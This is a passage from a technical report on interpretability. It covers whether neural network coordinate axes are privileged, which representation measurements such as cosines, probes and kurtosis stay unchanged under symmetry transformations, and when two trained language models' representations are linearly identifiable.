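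Adam's speed also depends partly on the coordinates it works in. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 trained significantly worse with Adam after a rotation that mixed all its parameters. This seems to conflict with the results of Elhage and colleagues, whose rotated models performed no worse. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) suggests an explanation. Rotations did more harm when they mixed larger groups of weights, and no significant harm when they mixed only the weights feeding a single output neuron. Rotating the residual stream mixes exactly those weights in a matrix that reads from the stream. Adam can therefore benefit from the coordinates of the weights as a whole without needing any particular axes for the stream.

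### Replacing Adam

The direct test is to change the optimiser and see whether the outliers disappear. Kaul, Ma and colleagues did this in *From Attention to Activation* (2025), using a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. They compared Adam with RMSProp, which also divides by a running average of squared gradients, and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches of data.

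They also built a new optimiser, OrthoAdam. It draws a fixed random rotation for each weight matrix and applies it to that matrix's gradients. It computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, then rotates the step back. OrthoAdam therefore adjusts step sizes as Adam does, but along axes unrelated to the ones in which the model stores its weights.

Most of their models also used a modified softmax. Ordinary softmax forces a head's attention weights to sum to one, and they argue that a head with nothing relevant to attend to therefore puts most of its weight on the first token. Adding 1 to the denominator lets the head give almost no weight to any token. The results below include perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

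| Optimiser | Softmax | Normalisation gains | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Modified | One shared | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Modified | One shared | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | Modified | One shared | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | Modified | One shared | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | One shared | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | One shared | 323 | 27.3 |
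| OrthoAdam | Modified | One per coordinate | 381 | 26.7 |

The first five rows strongly support the suspicion about Adam. The SGD models trained for eight times as long, but the one with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam's, so poor training doesn't explain its low kurtosis. OrthoAdam gives a cleaner comparison because it matches Adam's perplexity in the same number of steps. The result also held at 1.4 billion parameters, where OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced the kurtosis of all tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0 at the same perplexity.

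The last two rows show that Adam isn't the only possible cause. Giving each coordinate its own gain also breaks the model's rotational symmetry, and with separate gains the outliers returned even under OrthoAdam. Folding the gains into the next matrices after training gives a network with full rotational symmetry, but the network was still trained without it. Many models in use have separate gains, so changing the optimiser alone may not remove their privileged basis.

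The effect of the softmax is harder to explain, because its definition doesn't involve the axes of the residual stream. In the GPT-2 models trained with OrthoAdam and the ordinary softmax, the remaining outliers were mostly on the first token. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis of the later tokens at 170, and only combining it with the modified softmax reduced this to 6.9. Kaul and colleagues describe the outliers and the attention to the first token as unrelated problems, but the Llama result suggests that they interact.

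### What the outlier dimensions do

Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier channels are an artefact of the optimiser and correspond to nothing meaningful in the input. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found that many of them nevertheless serve a function. They studied the last layer of eight models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier only if its median activation over 50,000 text fragments was among the most extreme 1% of values in the layer, which is a stricter test than a single value above 6. Each model had between 4 and 38 such dimensions out of several thousand.

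Setting the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B to zero lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token from 43.0% to 34.3%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen dimensions never changed any model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. When Macocco and colleagues instead kept only the outlier dimensions, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for about 30% of the fragments. These dimensions add a nearly constant amount to the scores of common words, and the remaining dimensions outweigh it when the context calls for a rarer word. Five of the eight models followed this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outliers had little effect.

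The two accounts are compatible. A bonus for common words is useful in any frame, and the optimiser or the gains may only determine that it falls on a few coordinates instead of along an arbitrary direction. Models trained with OrthoAdam predict text about as well without outliers, so they presumably favour common words in some other way. In Pythia-12B, many of the largest gains and biases in the final normalisation are on the outlier dimensions, which fits the evidence that gains can create a privileged basis.

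### Weight decay fixes lengths and angles

Weight decay is a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. It doesn't single out any axes, but it favours some frames over others when the symmetry group contains more than rotations and reflections.

If two successive weights affect the output only through their product, and w₁w₂ = 4, then the pairs (4, 1) and (2, 2) compute the same function, but the penalty w₁² + w₂² is 17 for the first and 8 for the second. Since (w₁ − w₂)² can't be negative, w₁² + w₂² is at least 2w₁w₂ = 8, and only (2, 2) and (−2, −2) reach that minimum. Without the penalty, we could multiply w₁ by any nonzero number and divide w₂ by the same number without changing the output. To also keep the penalty at its minimum, that number must be 1 or −1, so the symmetry group shrinks from GL(1) to O(1).

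The same happens to matrices. Let W₁ produce a hidden layer of width d with no nonlinearity, and let W₂ read from it. Write |M|² for the sum of the squared entries of a matrix M, and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. After a change of coordinates D, the penalty is

|DW₁|² + |W₂D⁻¹|² = tr(P W₁W₁ᵀ) + tr(P⁻¹ W₂ᵀW₂), where P = DᵀD.

So the penalty depends on D only through P, and P is the identity exactly when D is a rotation or reflection. If both matrices have rank d, the right-hand side is strictly convex in P and has a single minimum. Once the weights have reached it, which happens when W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂, the penalty stays at its minimum only if D is in O(d), so weight decay has reduced the group of allowed transformations from GL(d) to O(d).

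In a transformer, this matters mostly inside attention heads, where the architecture allows any invertible change of basis for the values and, without rotary encoding, for the queries and keys. In a ReLU layer, the penalty removes the freedom to rescale units but not the freedom to permute them.

Training approaches this minimum gradually. Under gradient descent with very small steps and no weight decay, the difference w₁² − w₂² never changes, so a pair that starts at (4, 1) keeps a difference of 15 however long it trains. A penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²) makes the difference shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt) over training time t. After a short run or with weak decay, the relative sizes of the two weights may still largely reflect their initial values. Adam doesn't conserve this difference, so this calculation doesn't directly apply to it.

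The sizes also affect further training. If we multiply one matrix by c and divide its partner by c, the gradient of the enlarged matrix becomes c times smaller, and gradient descent changes that matrix c² times less relative to its size. Gradient descent is therefore not equivariant under rescalings, although it is under rotations. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) rescaled pairs of matrices this way in a partly trained transformer with 124 million parameters. The validation loss barely changed at first, but after further training the perplexity was 3.78 higher than in an unaltered run. Periodically rescaling each pair so that both matrices had equal size brought the perplexity back to within 0.02 of the unaltered run's.

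### Coordinate 17 in another model

If two copies of an architecture, trained from different random weights, both have a kurtosis far above 3, each has special coordinates, but these needn't have the same numbers. Renumbering the coordinates leaves the architecture, the weight penalty, Adam's behaviour and the distribution of the initial weights unchanged. The largest outlier is therefore exactly as likely to land on coordinate 17 as on coordinate 803. Adam and the gains can make the axes special as a set, but they don't determine which axis gets which role.

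For this reason, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared separately trained image networks by first matching their neurons, for instance by pairing each neuron in one network with one in the other. According to *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), the axes of separately trained convolutional networks align better than chance after units are matched, even across architectures and training sets. But the match is far from exact. Godfrey and colleagues confirm earlier findings that networks trained from different seeds are not simply reordered copies of one another.

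Something similar holds for language models. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares pairs of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters that differ in random seed and data order. At 29 points during training, it measures how much better two models match in their own coordinates than after a random rotation. Before training, the advantage averaged 0.003, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the architecture alone contributes little. Most of the increase came after about 30,000 steps, or 60 billion tokens, and the advantage was still growing at the last checkpoint. Two models may therefore share much less of a basis early in training than at the end.

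## Step three: sorting measurements by what they survive

A researcher who knows a layer's symmetry group can work out in advance which measurements describe the network and which depend on the choice of coordinates. Most cases involve one of three groups: permutations for a GELU layer, O(d) for a residual stream with RMSNorm, and GL(d) for a linear hidden layer or the values inside an attention head. Each group contains the one before it, so a measurement that is unchanged under GL(d) is also unchanged under the other two.

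In the table, "yes" means the value stays the same under every transformation in the group, provided the surrounding weights compensate. If a measurement involves a probe, the researcher refits the probe in the new frame.

| Measurement | Permutations | O(d) | GL(d) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | The next weights undo the change |
| Effect of an intervention transformed along with the coordinates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adding Dv to Dh gives D(h + v) |
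| Rank of the matrix of activations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Invertible maps keep independent vectors independent |
| Accuracy of a linear probe, no penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | The readout wD⁻¹ gives the values that w gave before |
| Accuracy of a linear probe, ridge penalty | Yes | Yes | No | The penalty depends on the readout's length |
| Cosine between two representations | Yes | Yes | No | Only rotations, reflections and overall scaling preserve all angles |
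| Norm of a representation | Yes | Yes | No | Other maps stretch vectors |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | Yes | No | The ranking uses distances or angles |
| Variances of the principal components | Yes | Yes | No | Rotations carry the components along, but stretching changes them |
| Steering strength in raw units | Yes | Yes | No | A unit of length means something different after stretching |
| Neuron sparsity (share of entries near zero) | Yes | No | No | A rotation spreads one large entry over many |
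| Kurtosis of the entries | Yes | No | No | Same reason as for sparsity |
| Value of coordinate 17 | No | No | No | Even reordering moves it |

Measurements that aren't in the table can be sorted with a shortcut from *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026). Two sets of activations differ by a rotation or reflection exactly when they have the same dot product for every pair of inputs, so a measurement on activations survives O(d) if it can be computed from those dot products alone. To survive GL(d), it may use only the lists of values that linear readouts can produce on the inputs.

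A ReLU layer fits neither column exactly because it allows positive scalings as well as permutations. Those scalings preserve the number of entries that are exactly zero, but they can change the kurtosis and the cosine.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) relates the rank of a layer's activations, meaning the number of dimensions they span, to the number of parameters that can vary freely. If the activations span only r of d dimensions on some dataset, each row of the next matrix can change in d − r independent ways without affecting the output on that data. In practice, researchers usually count the dimensions whose variance exceeds a threshold, and that count is invariant only under orthogonal transformations, O(d).

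### Probes and interventions need care

Ridge regression picks the readout w that minimises the squared prediction error plus λ|w|². With a single coordinate h and target y, its prediction is

h · Σhy / (Σh² + λ).

If we multiply every activation by c, the ridge prediction becomes h · Σhy / (Σh² + λ/c²), so making the activations ten times larger weakens the penalty a hundredfold. If we instead multiply them by a general invertible matrix D, the penalty on the original readout w becomes w(DᵀD)⁻¹wᵀ, which changes it by different amounts in different directions. Tuning λ separately in each frame corrects for an overall change of scale, but not for these differences between directions.

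The row for probes without a penalty relies on the assumption that the data determine the best readout. With 500 labelled examples and a layer of width 4,096, many readouts usually fit the training labels perfectly. The software returns one of them, perhaps the one with the smallest weights or the one its optimiser reaches first, and which one it returns generally depends on the frame. Accuracy on new examples can therefore change under GL(d) even without a penalty.

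An intervention survives only if the researcher transforms every part of it. Replacing a whole representation with one from another input is safe, because D transforms both vectors. Removing a direction is harder, because the usual method uses a dot product to measure the part of h that lies along v, then subtracts that part.

In the width-two example, removing the direction (0, 1) from the representation (1, 1) leaves (1, 0), and the readout (2, 1) gives 2. In the new coordinates, the representation is (2, 1), the direction is (1, 1) and the readout is (2, −1). Removing the direction by the usual method now leaves (0.5, −0.5), and the output is 1.5. To get 2 again, one has to transform the original projection matrix P into DPD⁻¹.

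Steering has the same problem. Adding a vector of length 1 along (0, 1) raises the original output by 1. Adding a vector of length 1 along (1, 1) in the new frame raises it by 0.71, so a steering strength of 1 is a weaker intervention in the new frame.

### The metric behind the cosine

If u and v become Du and Dv, their dot product becomes (Du)ᵀ(Dv) = uᵀDᵀDv. Writing G = DᵀD, we get

cos(Du, Dv) = uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) · √(vᵀGv)).

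So taking the cosine in the new frame gives the same result as measuring lengths and angles in the old frame with a different metric, G. In the width-two example, G has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). For u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the numerator is 1 and the lengths are 1 and √2, so the cosine is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, as in the first table of this report.

All cosines stay the same exactly when G is a multiple of the identity, which means D is a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling. If u and v don't lie on one line, then for any value strictly between −1 and 1, some D gives them that cosine.

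Restricting how unevenly D stretches the space limits how much D can change a cosine. The condition number κ is the largest factor by which D stretches any vector divided by the smallest. If two vectors are perpendicular, the absolute value of their cosine after applying D is at most (κ² − 1)/(κ² + 1). This bound is already 0.6 when κ is 2, and it is 0.995 when κ is 20.

To see what happens to typical pairs, Cain repeated the earlier image-classifier experiment with increasing values of κ. Cain transformed the last hidden layer of a small convolutional network that had reached 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after five passes through the data.

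At κ = 1 the cosines didn't change, as expected from the algebra. At κ = 20 they changed by about 0.08 on average, and the neighbour overlap fell to 0.63, which corresponds to keeping between seven and eight of the ten neighbours. The nearest neighbour changed for 37% of inputs. The predictions never changed.

The average change is far below the worst case, because most pairs don't lie along the directions that D stretches most unevenly. But κ can be well above 20 in practice. In Cain's network for handwritten digits, the largest variance along any direction was about 2,400 times the smallest, so whitening, which rescales all directions to equal variance, has a κ of about 49.

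Cain's experiments put D directly before a linear classifier, with no normalisation in between. If a ReLU produces the hidden layer, as is common, applying a general D requires an extra matrix. In that case, the experiments show how much the cosine depends on the frame, but not that two trained copies of the same architecture would differ by such a D.

### An earlier case from recommender systems

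In matrix factorisation, the training objective itself can leave the coordinate frame undetermined. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) analyses a model that predicts which items a user will choose. A matrix X records past choices, with one row per user and one column per item. Training finds two matrices A and B such that XABᵀ approximates X. The rows of XA are user vectors, the rows of B are item vectors, and the predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their vectors.

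If D is diagonal and invertible, replacing A by AD and B by BD⁻¹ leaves every score unchanged but generally changes the cosines between items. Whether training removes this freedom depends on the penalty. Steck and colleagues compared two:

- λ|ABᵀ|² depends only on the product, so every D gives an equally good solution.
- λ(|XA|² + |B|²) penalises the two factors separately and leaves only rotations and reflections, which don't affect cosines.

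The first penalty allows any invertible matrix, since only the product matters. The second reduces the group of allowed matrices from GL(k) to O(k), where k is the length of the vectors, as weight decay does in a linear hidden layer.

With the first penalty and as many dimensions as items, the choice of D changes the cosines but not the recommendations. One choice makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. Another makes the cosines between users the same as in the raw data, so they reflect nothing the model learned about which users are similar.

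Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and fitted 50-dimensional vectors. Three moderate choices of D produced very different similarities between items. They used simulated data because they knew of no good measure of semantic similarity to check against. They left open whether the unique cosines under the second penalty are the most useful, and the algebra gives no reason to think they must be.

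Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the training objective is at fault and that the item vectors should be held at length one during training. Normalising them afterwards can't help, because the cosine already divides by the lengths. Bouhsine gives a proof that no diagonal D other than the identity keeps all the item vectors at length one, but the proof has a gap.

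Two items at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the axes by √1.5 and √0.5 moves them to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), which raises their cosine to 0.5. Both items still have length one, and dividing the user vectors' coordinates by the same factors leaves every user-item dot product unchanged.

Enough varied items would rule this out. Each item b gives one equation, bᵀGb = 1, and a symmetric k × k matrix G has k(k + 1)/2 free entries. For k = 50 that is 1,275, more than the 1,000 items in the simulation by Steck and colleagues, so normalising the items alone would still leave some freedom at that size. Contrastive training, which Bouhsine recommends, usually normalises both sides of the dot product, adding many more equations. The remedy is therefore sound with enough data, which one can check by comparing the number of equations with the number of free entries.

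### Where the distortion reaches in a transformer

The exact symmetries of a residual stream with RMSNorm are rotations and reflections, which make up O(d), and one overall scale. None of these changes the cosine between two residual-stream vectors, so Cain's argument doesn't make that cosine arbitrary. LayerNorm allows fewer rotations. It also allows changes to the mean, which the layers don't read, but subtracting the mean before taking the cosine removes their effect. Cosines between different layers of one model survive too, because the whole stream shares one rotation. A cosine may still measure similarity poorly for other reasons, for example when a few outlier dimensions dominate it.

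A vector recorded after the normalisation gains has an arbitrary scale on each axis, because one can multiply a gain by any nonzero number and divide the matching column of the next matrix by the same number without changing the network's output. The rows of the unembedding have the same arbitrary scaling, so folding the last gains into that matrix will generally change the cosine between two tokens.

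Inside an attention head, the cosine between two tokens' value vectors also has no fixed meaning, because the head's values allow any invertible change of basis. Queries and keys have the same freedom without rotary encoding. For heads with rotary encoding, *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) gives the group derived earlier, which consists of a rotation and a positive rescaling in each plane. The rescalings are enough to change cosines.

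The simplest remedy is to multiply the value vector v by the output matrix W_O first. Bushnaq and colleagues note that only the product W_O W_V affects a head's output. A change of basis for the values cancels in W_O v, which is a vector in the residual stream, where the cosine is safe to use again.

The same freedom affects gradient measurements, because scaling a head's query matrix up and its key matrix down by the same factor changes the size of both gradients. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested whether this matters when people rank heads by gradient size and delete the lowest. In 66 tests on text classifiers, typically one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three after rescaling.

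In the most damaging of 14 pruning tests, two copies of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions before pruning. The rankings selected 22 heads to delete from each copy, and the two sets differed in four heads. One pruned copy scored 94.8% and the other 50.9%, which is close to guessing. Deliberate rescaling produced these results. In the eight public models that Kim examined, scale factors between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to balance the paired matrices, so training alone doesn't seem to move models far from balance.

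### Axes hidden inside a longer calculation

A calculation can appear invariant under O(d) but contain a step that depends on the axes. Karasan found such a step in parallel analysis, a method for deciding how many principal components to keep. The method shuffles the values of each coordinate separately across the data, which removes the correlations between coordinates, and then keeps the leading components whose variance exceeds what the shuffled data would give.

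Rotation preserves the variances of the real components but not those of the shuffled components. Suppose two-dimensional data have all their variance, say 2, along one direction. If that direction is a coordinate axis, shuffling still leaves a variance of 2 along it, so the real component's variance doesn't exceed the shuffled one's and the method keeps no components. After a rotation by 45°, each coordinate has a variance of 1. The shuffled data then have a variance of about 1 in every direction, and the method keeps one component.

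Karasan tested this on five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The measurement used parallel analysis to judge whether a retrieved text contained the evidence for an answer. Karasan applied five random changes of frame to each model and confirmed that the outputs still matched. In the median comparison, 79% of texts got a different number of components and 26% of the judgements flipped. The number typically changed by only 2 out of about 39, so many judgements must have been close to the threshold.

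Reshuffling with a new random seed in the original frame flipped none of 1,200 judgements, so randomness in the method doesn't explain the effect. Karasan also built two scores from dot products alone. They changed by less than 0.0000001 under the same transformations and distinguished the texts about as well as the original score.

Many pipelines begin by rescaling each coordinate to unit variance, and that step depends on the axes in the same way. Rotated models are also used in practice. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models in 4-bit arithmetic, rotates a model's weights and activations to remove outliers. Measuring kurtosis or neuron sparsity on the rotated copy would give quite different results from measuring it on the original, although before rounding to 4 bits the two compute the same function in exact arithmetic.

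### A rescaling that varies with depth

The transformations so far have treated every layer of the residual stream in the same way. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) considers one that rescales each layer by a different amount. The paper uses the Jacobian lens to study how language models bring information into a form they can report. For each layer ℓ, a matrix J_ℓ gives the average effect of a small change in the stream at that layer on the stream at the last layer, L. The lens multiplies the representation h_ℓ by J_ℓ, then applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding.

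A block in a standard transformer adds its output F_ℓ to the stream:

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + F_ℓ(norm(h_{ℓ−1})).

Choose a positive number a_ℓ for each layer. We want a network whose stream is a_ℓh_ℓ and whose outputs are the same. Scale the embedding by its own factor, then change each block to

h′_ℓ = (a_ℓ/a_{ℓ−1}) · [h′_{ℓ−1} + a_{ℓ−1}F_ℓ(norm(h′_{ℓ−1}))].

If h′_{ℓ−1} = a_{ℓ−1}h_{ℓ−1}, the normalisation removes the factor a_{ℓ−1}, so F_ℓ receives the same input. The bracket is then a_{ℓ−1}h_ℓ, and h′_ℓ = a_ℓh_ℓ. This holds at every layer by induction. The final normalisation removes a_L, so the output probabilities don't change.

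A small change in the stream at layer ℓ is now a_ℓ times as large, and its effect on the last layer is a_L times as large. Therefore

J′_ℓ = (a_L/a_ℓ) · J_ℓ.

We can make J_ℓ as large or small as we like at any layer before the last by rescaling the layers by different factors. Rescaling them all equally leaves J_ℓ unchanged. In both cases the lens gives the same readings, because J′_ℓh′_ℓ = a_L·J_ℓh_ℓ and the final normalisation removes a_L. Mazaheri concludes that we can't base any claim on norms of J_ℓ or on any other quantity that changes with its scale.

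Mazaheri also checked the algebra on a model with 9 billion parameters, using a = 1 below layer 20 and a = 2 from layer 20 on. In 32-bit arithmetic, no output score changed by more than 0.000014. The average diagonal entry of J doubled at layer 19 and stayed the same at layer 20, as the formula predicts.

The construction departs from the standard architecture because it multiplies the skip connection by a_ℓ/a_{ℓ−1}, a factor ordinary skip connections don't have. Mazaheri acknowledges this and argues that computing the same function is enough. Whether it is enough depends on the claim. The objection succeeds against using the norms of J to argue that layer 20 matters more to the function than layer 10, because a network with identical outputs can reverse the order of those norms.

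But two trained copies of a standard transformer with RMSNorm can't differ by this rescaling. The architecture allows only one rotation Q and one scale for the whole stream, which turn J_ℓ into QJ_ℓQᵀ and leave its norm unchanged. Comparing these norms between two seeds is therefore well defined. The comparison describes how training set the weights within that architecture, and it doesn't carry over to a model that scales its skip connections.

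Some existing models depart from the standard architecture in a similar way. *SliceGPT* (2024) compresses language models by deleting rows and columns of their matrices. It gives each block its own rotation and puts an extra matrix on the skip connection to convert between rotations. This preserves cosines within a layer but not between layers.

One can also make the measurement invariant under Mazaheri's rescaling by multiplying |J_ℓ| by |h_ℓ|/|h_L|, using typical lengths for h_ℓ and h_L, so that the rescaling factors cancel. The result compares the relative change at the last layer with the relative change at layer ℓ, so it needs no unit of length.

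### Testing a measurement

When the algebra is unclear, or a pipeline has too many steps to check by hand, one can rewrite the model at random and measure again.

1. Find the symmetry group of the layer and fold in the normalisation gains.
2. Draw a random element of the group. For O(d), fill a square matrix with normally distributed numbers and take the orthogonal factor of its QR decomposition. For LayerNorm, draw a rotation of the d − 1 dimensions perpendicular to the all-ones vector and leave that vector fixed. For GL(d), combine random rotations with unequal stretches and record the condition number.
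3. Rewrite the weights. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, multiply the embedding vectors, the matrices that write to the stream and any biases they add by Q on the left. Multiply the matrices that read from it by Qᵀ on the right.
4. Run both models in 32-bit arithmetic on the same inputs and compare the output scores.
5. Repeat the measurement with the same inputs and random seeds.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a short proof that step 3 works if no gain remains between the normalisation and the reading matrices.

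Kim stresses that the test is invalid if the outputs differ by more than rounding error, because the rewritten model may compute a different function. Mazaheri found that the depth-varying rescaling drifted by about 3% in bfloat16, the 16-bit format common for language models, which is enough to hide a mistake in the rewriting. Karasan required errors below 0.0001. A large condition number amplifies rounding error, so it's best to begin with a moderate one.

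If the measurement changes by more than rounding error and any randomness in the method can explain, it depends on the frame. If it stays the same after a few draws, that is good evidence of invariance, but only under the group from which the transformations were drawn. For example, random permutations will never show that the kurtosis depends on the frame, and neither will random rotations for the cosine.

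For probes and SAEs, the researcher also has to choose whether to transform the old one or train a new one. A correctly transformed probe gives the same values by construction, so it tests only the code. Training a new one tests whether the whole procedure depends on the frame.

The size of the change is useful too. Suppose the cosine between two inputs' representations is 0.05 higher in one model than in another, at a linear hidden layer with no normalisation after it. If random changes of frame within a single model typically move such cosines by 0.13, as in Cain's digits network, the difference could come entirely from the coordinates.

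## Step four: deciding whether two trained models can share a frame

Two separately trained models can share a frame only if some map takes the first model's representations onto the second's, and the architecture doesn't guarantee that such a map exists. The theorem mentioned earlier guarantees one for the last representation of a language model if the two models give exactly the same outputs.

### Equal outputs and the last representation

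Let f(x) be a language model's context vector (its last representation) after a text x, and let g(y) be its vector for the token y. The softmax turns their dot products into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. The function f can be a network of any depth. Image classifiers have the same form, with classes in place of tokens. A separate bias for each token fits in too, if we append a constant 1 to f(x) and the bias to g(y).

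Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that models of this form are linearly identifiable, which means that if two of them give the same output probabilities, their last representations are equal up to an invertible linear map. The result requires the two models to have the same width d and a diversity condition to hold. As later papers state this condition, the context vectors of one of the models must span all d dimensions, and so must the differences between its token vectors.

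The proof is short.

1. Pick a reference token y₀. The sum in the denominator cancels from the ratio of two probabilities, so log [p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. If a second model f′, g′ gives the same probabilities, then f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)) for every text and token.
3. Choose d tokens whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent in the first model. Make these differences the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences for the same tokens the columns of L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so f(x) = Af′(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.
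4. The same A works for every text. Since the vectors f(x) span d dimensions, A has rank d and is invertible. Putting f = Af′ back into step 2 shows that the token differences transform by the inverse transpose of A, which is the rule for readouts.

The formula for A contains only token vectors, so one can compute it from d + 1 rows of each unembedding without running either model. If different choices of tokens give clearly different matrices, the two models' outputs can't be equal.

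RMSNorm restricts the map further. If we fold the final gains into the unembedding, every context vector has length √d in both models, so A must preserve those lengths. As with the unit-length item vectors in step three, this makes A a rotation or reflection if the vectors are numerous and varied enough. Two such models with identical outputs would also have the same cosines between their last representations.

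Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, proved a related result for conditional energy-based models, whose energy is also a dot product of two learned feature vectors. Under conditions they call mild, the features are unique up to the order and scale of their coordinates.

### When diversity fails

Spanning d dimensions takes d differences, and therefore at least d + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most 1,600. A classifier with ten classes and a last layer of width 512 has only nine differences, so at least 503 dimensions have no effect on the probabilities. Two such classifiers can agree on every output while their representations have nothing in common along those dimensions.

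*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how this breaks the theorem. Suppose three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A context vector (a, b) then gives the scores a, a + b and a − b, and the softmax cancels the shared a. With b = 1, the probabilities are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09 whatever a is.

Suppose that three texts have the context vectors (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) in one model and (0, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 1) in another. The two models' outputs are the same, but the second vector is the midpoint of the other two only in the first model. Linear maps preserve midpoints, so no linear map turns one model's vectors into the other's. Marconato and colleagues instead distort the first coordinate with a cosine wave, which also rules out a linear map.

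### Models of different widths

The original theorem also doesn't cover two models of different widths. Marconato and colleagues remove both restrictions by separating the part of each vector that affects the outputs from the part that doesn't.

Suppose every context vector has the form (a, b, 0) and every token difference has the form (c, 0, e). Their dot product is ac, which doesn't depend on b or e, so a model of width one with context vector a and token difference c gives the same probabilities.

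In general, let F be the space that the context vectors span and G the space that the token differences span. Projecting G onto F gives the effective part of the context space, and projecting F onto G gives the effective part of the token space. The two parts have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the model's effective complexity. It is 1 in the example. This dimension equals the rank of the table of log ratios from step 1 of the proof, which has one row per text and one column per token, so it depends only on the model's outputs.

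Marconato and colleagues prove that two models give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map connects the effective parts of their context vectors and a matching map connects the effective parts of their token differences, so that the dot products are preserved. They call this relation extended linear equivalence. It does not restrict anything outside the effective parts. The two models must have the same vocabulary, although they suggest that a version for the shared tokens might hold.

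### Properties that hold in all equivalent models or in none

Someone who finds a linear feature in one model may want to know whether every model with the same outputs must have it. Marconato and colleagues answer this for properties based on what they call relational linearity. Take a text s and a query q, such as a question about whether the text is in English. The model represents q linearly if there are a matrix B and a vector b such that, for every s,

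f(s followed by q) = B f(s) + b.

The full definition requires this only within a subspace of token differences that matter for the answer, such as the difference between "yes" and "no".

If diversity holds, a second model with the same outputs has f′ = Df for some invertible D. Substituting this gives

f′(s followed by q) = DBD⁻¹ f′(s) + Db,

so the second model represents q linearly too. The argument works equally well in the other direction, which means that the property holds in all models with a given distribution or in none. Without diversity, two more conditions are necessary. The answer subspace must lie in the effective part of the token space, and the directions of f(s) that B uses must lie in the effective part of the context space.

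Under similar conditions, relational linearity implies that a linear probe on f(s) can reproduce the probabilities the model would give to each answer after q. Researchers more often train probes on outside labels than on the model's own answers. These probes also carry over between models when diversity holds, because the readout w becomes wD⁻¹. When diversity fails, a probe may rely on dimensions that don't affect the outputs, and then it can succeed in one model and fail in another.

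Parallelism between difference vectors is less reliable, because equivalent models are only guaranteed to share it within the effective part. There, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when the log ratio of the first pair's probabilities is a fixed multiple of the second pair's in every context. This condition depends only on outputs, so all equivalent models share it. Components outside the effective part don't affect the outputs, so they can differ between equivalent models. In the width-three example, the token differences (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0) are parallel. Changing them to (1, 0, 5) and (2, 0, −3) leaves every probability the same but changes their cosine from 1 to −0.71.

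| Property of the last representation | Diversity holds | Diversity fails |
|---|---|---|
| Effective complexity | Shared | Shared |
| Relational linearity | Shared | Shared within the effective parts |
| Linear probe for an outside label | Shared | Can fail |
| Exactly parallel token differences | Shared | Shared only within the effective part |
| Roughly parallel token differences | Shared only if the map is a rotation, reflection or uniform scaling | Can fail |

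The last row matters most in practice, because the difference vectors that researchers find in trained models are only roughly parallel, and a general invertible map doesn't preserve the cosines between them.

Marconato and colleagues note that published plots of principal components often show parallel structure that their theorem doesn't guarantee. Large distortions outside the effective parts would dominate such plots, so trained models presumably have only small ones. They suggest that diversity may hold in these models, or that training tends to produce some equivalent models rather than others. Weight decay is one plausible cause of the latter, since it shrinks any component of a token vector that doesn't help prediction.

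### Nearly equal outputs

Two models that both matched the data distribution perfectly would have equal outputs. Trained models don't match it perfectly, partly because their width limits which distributions they can express, and partly because the softmax gives a nonzero probability even to texts that never occur.

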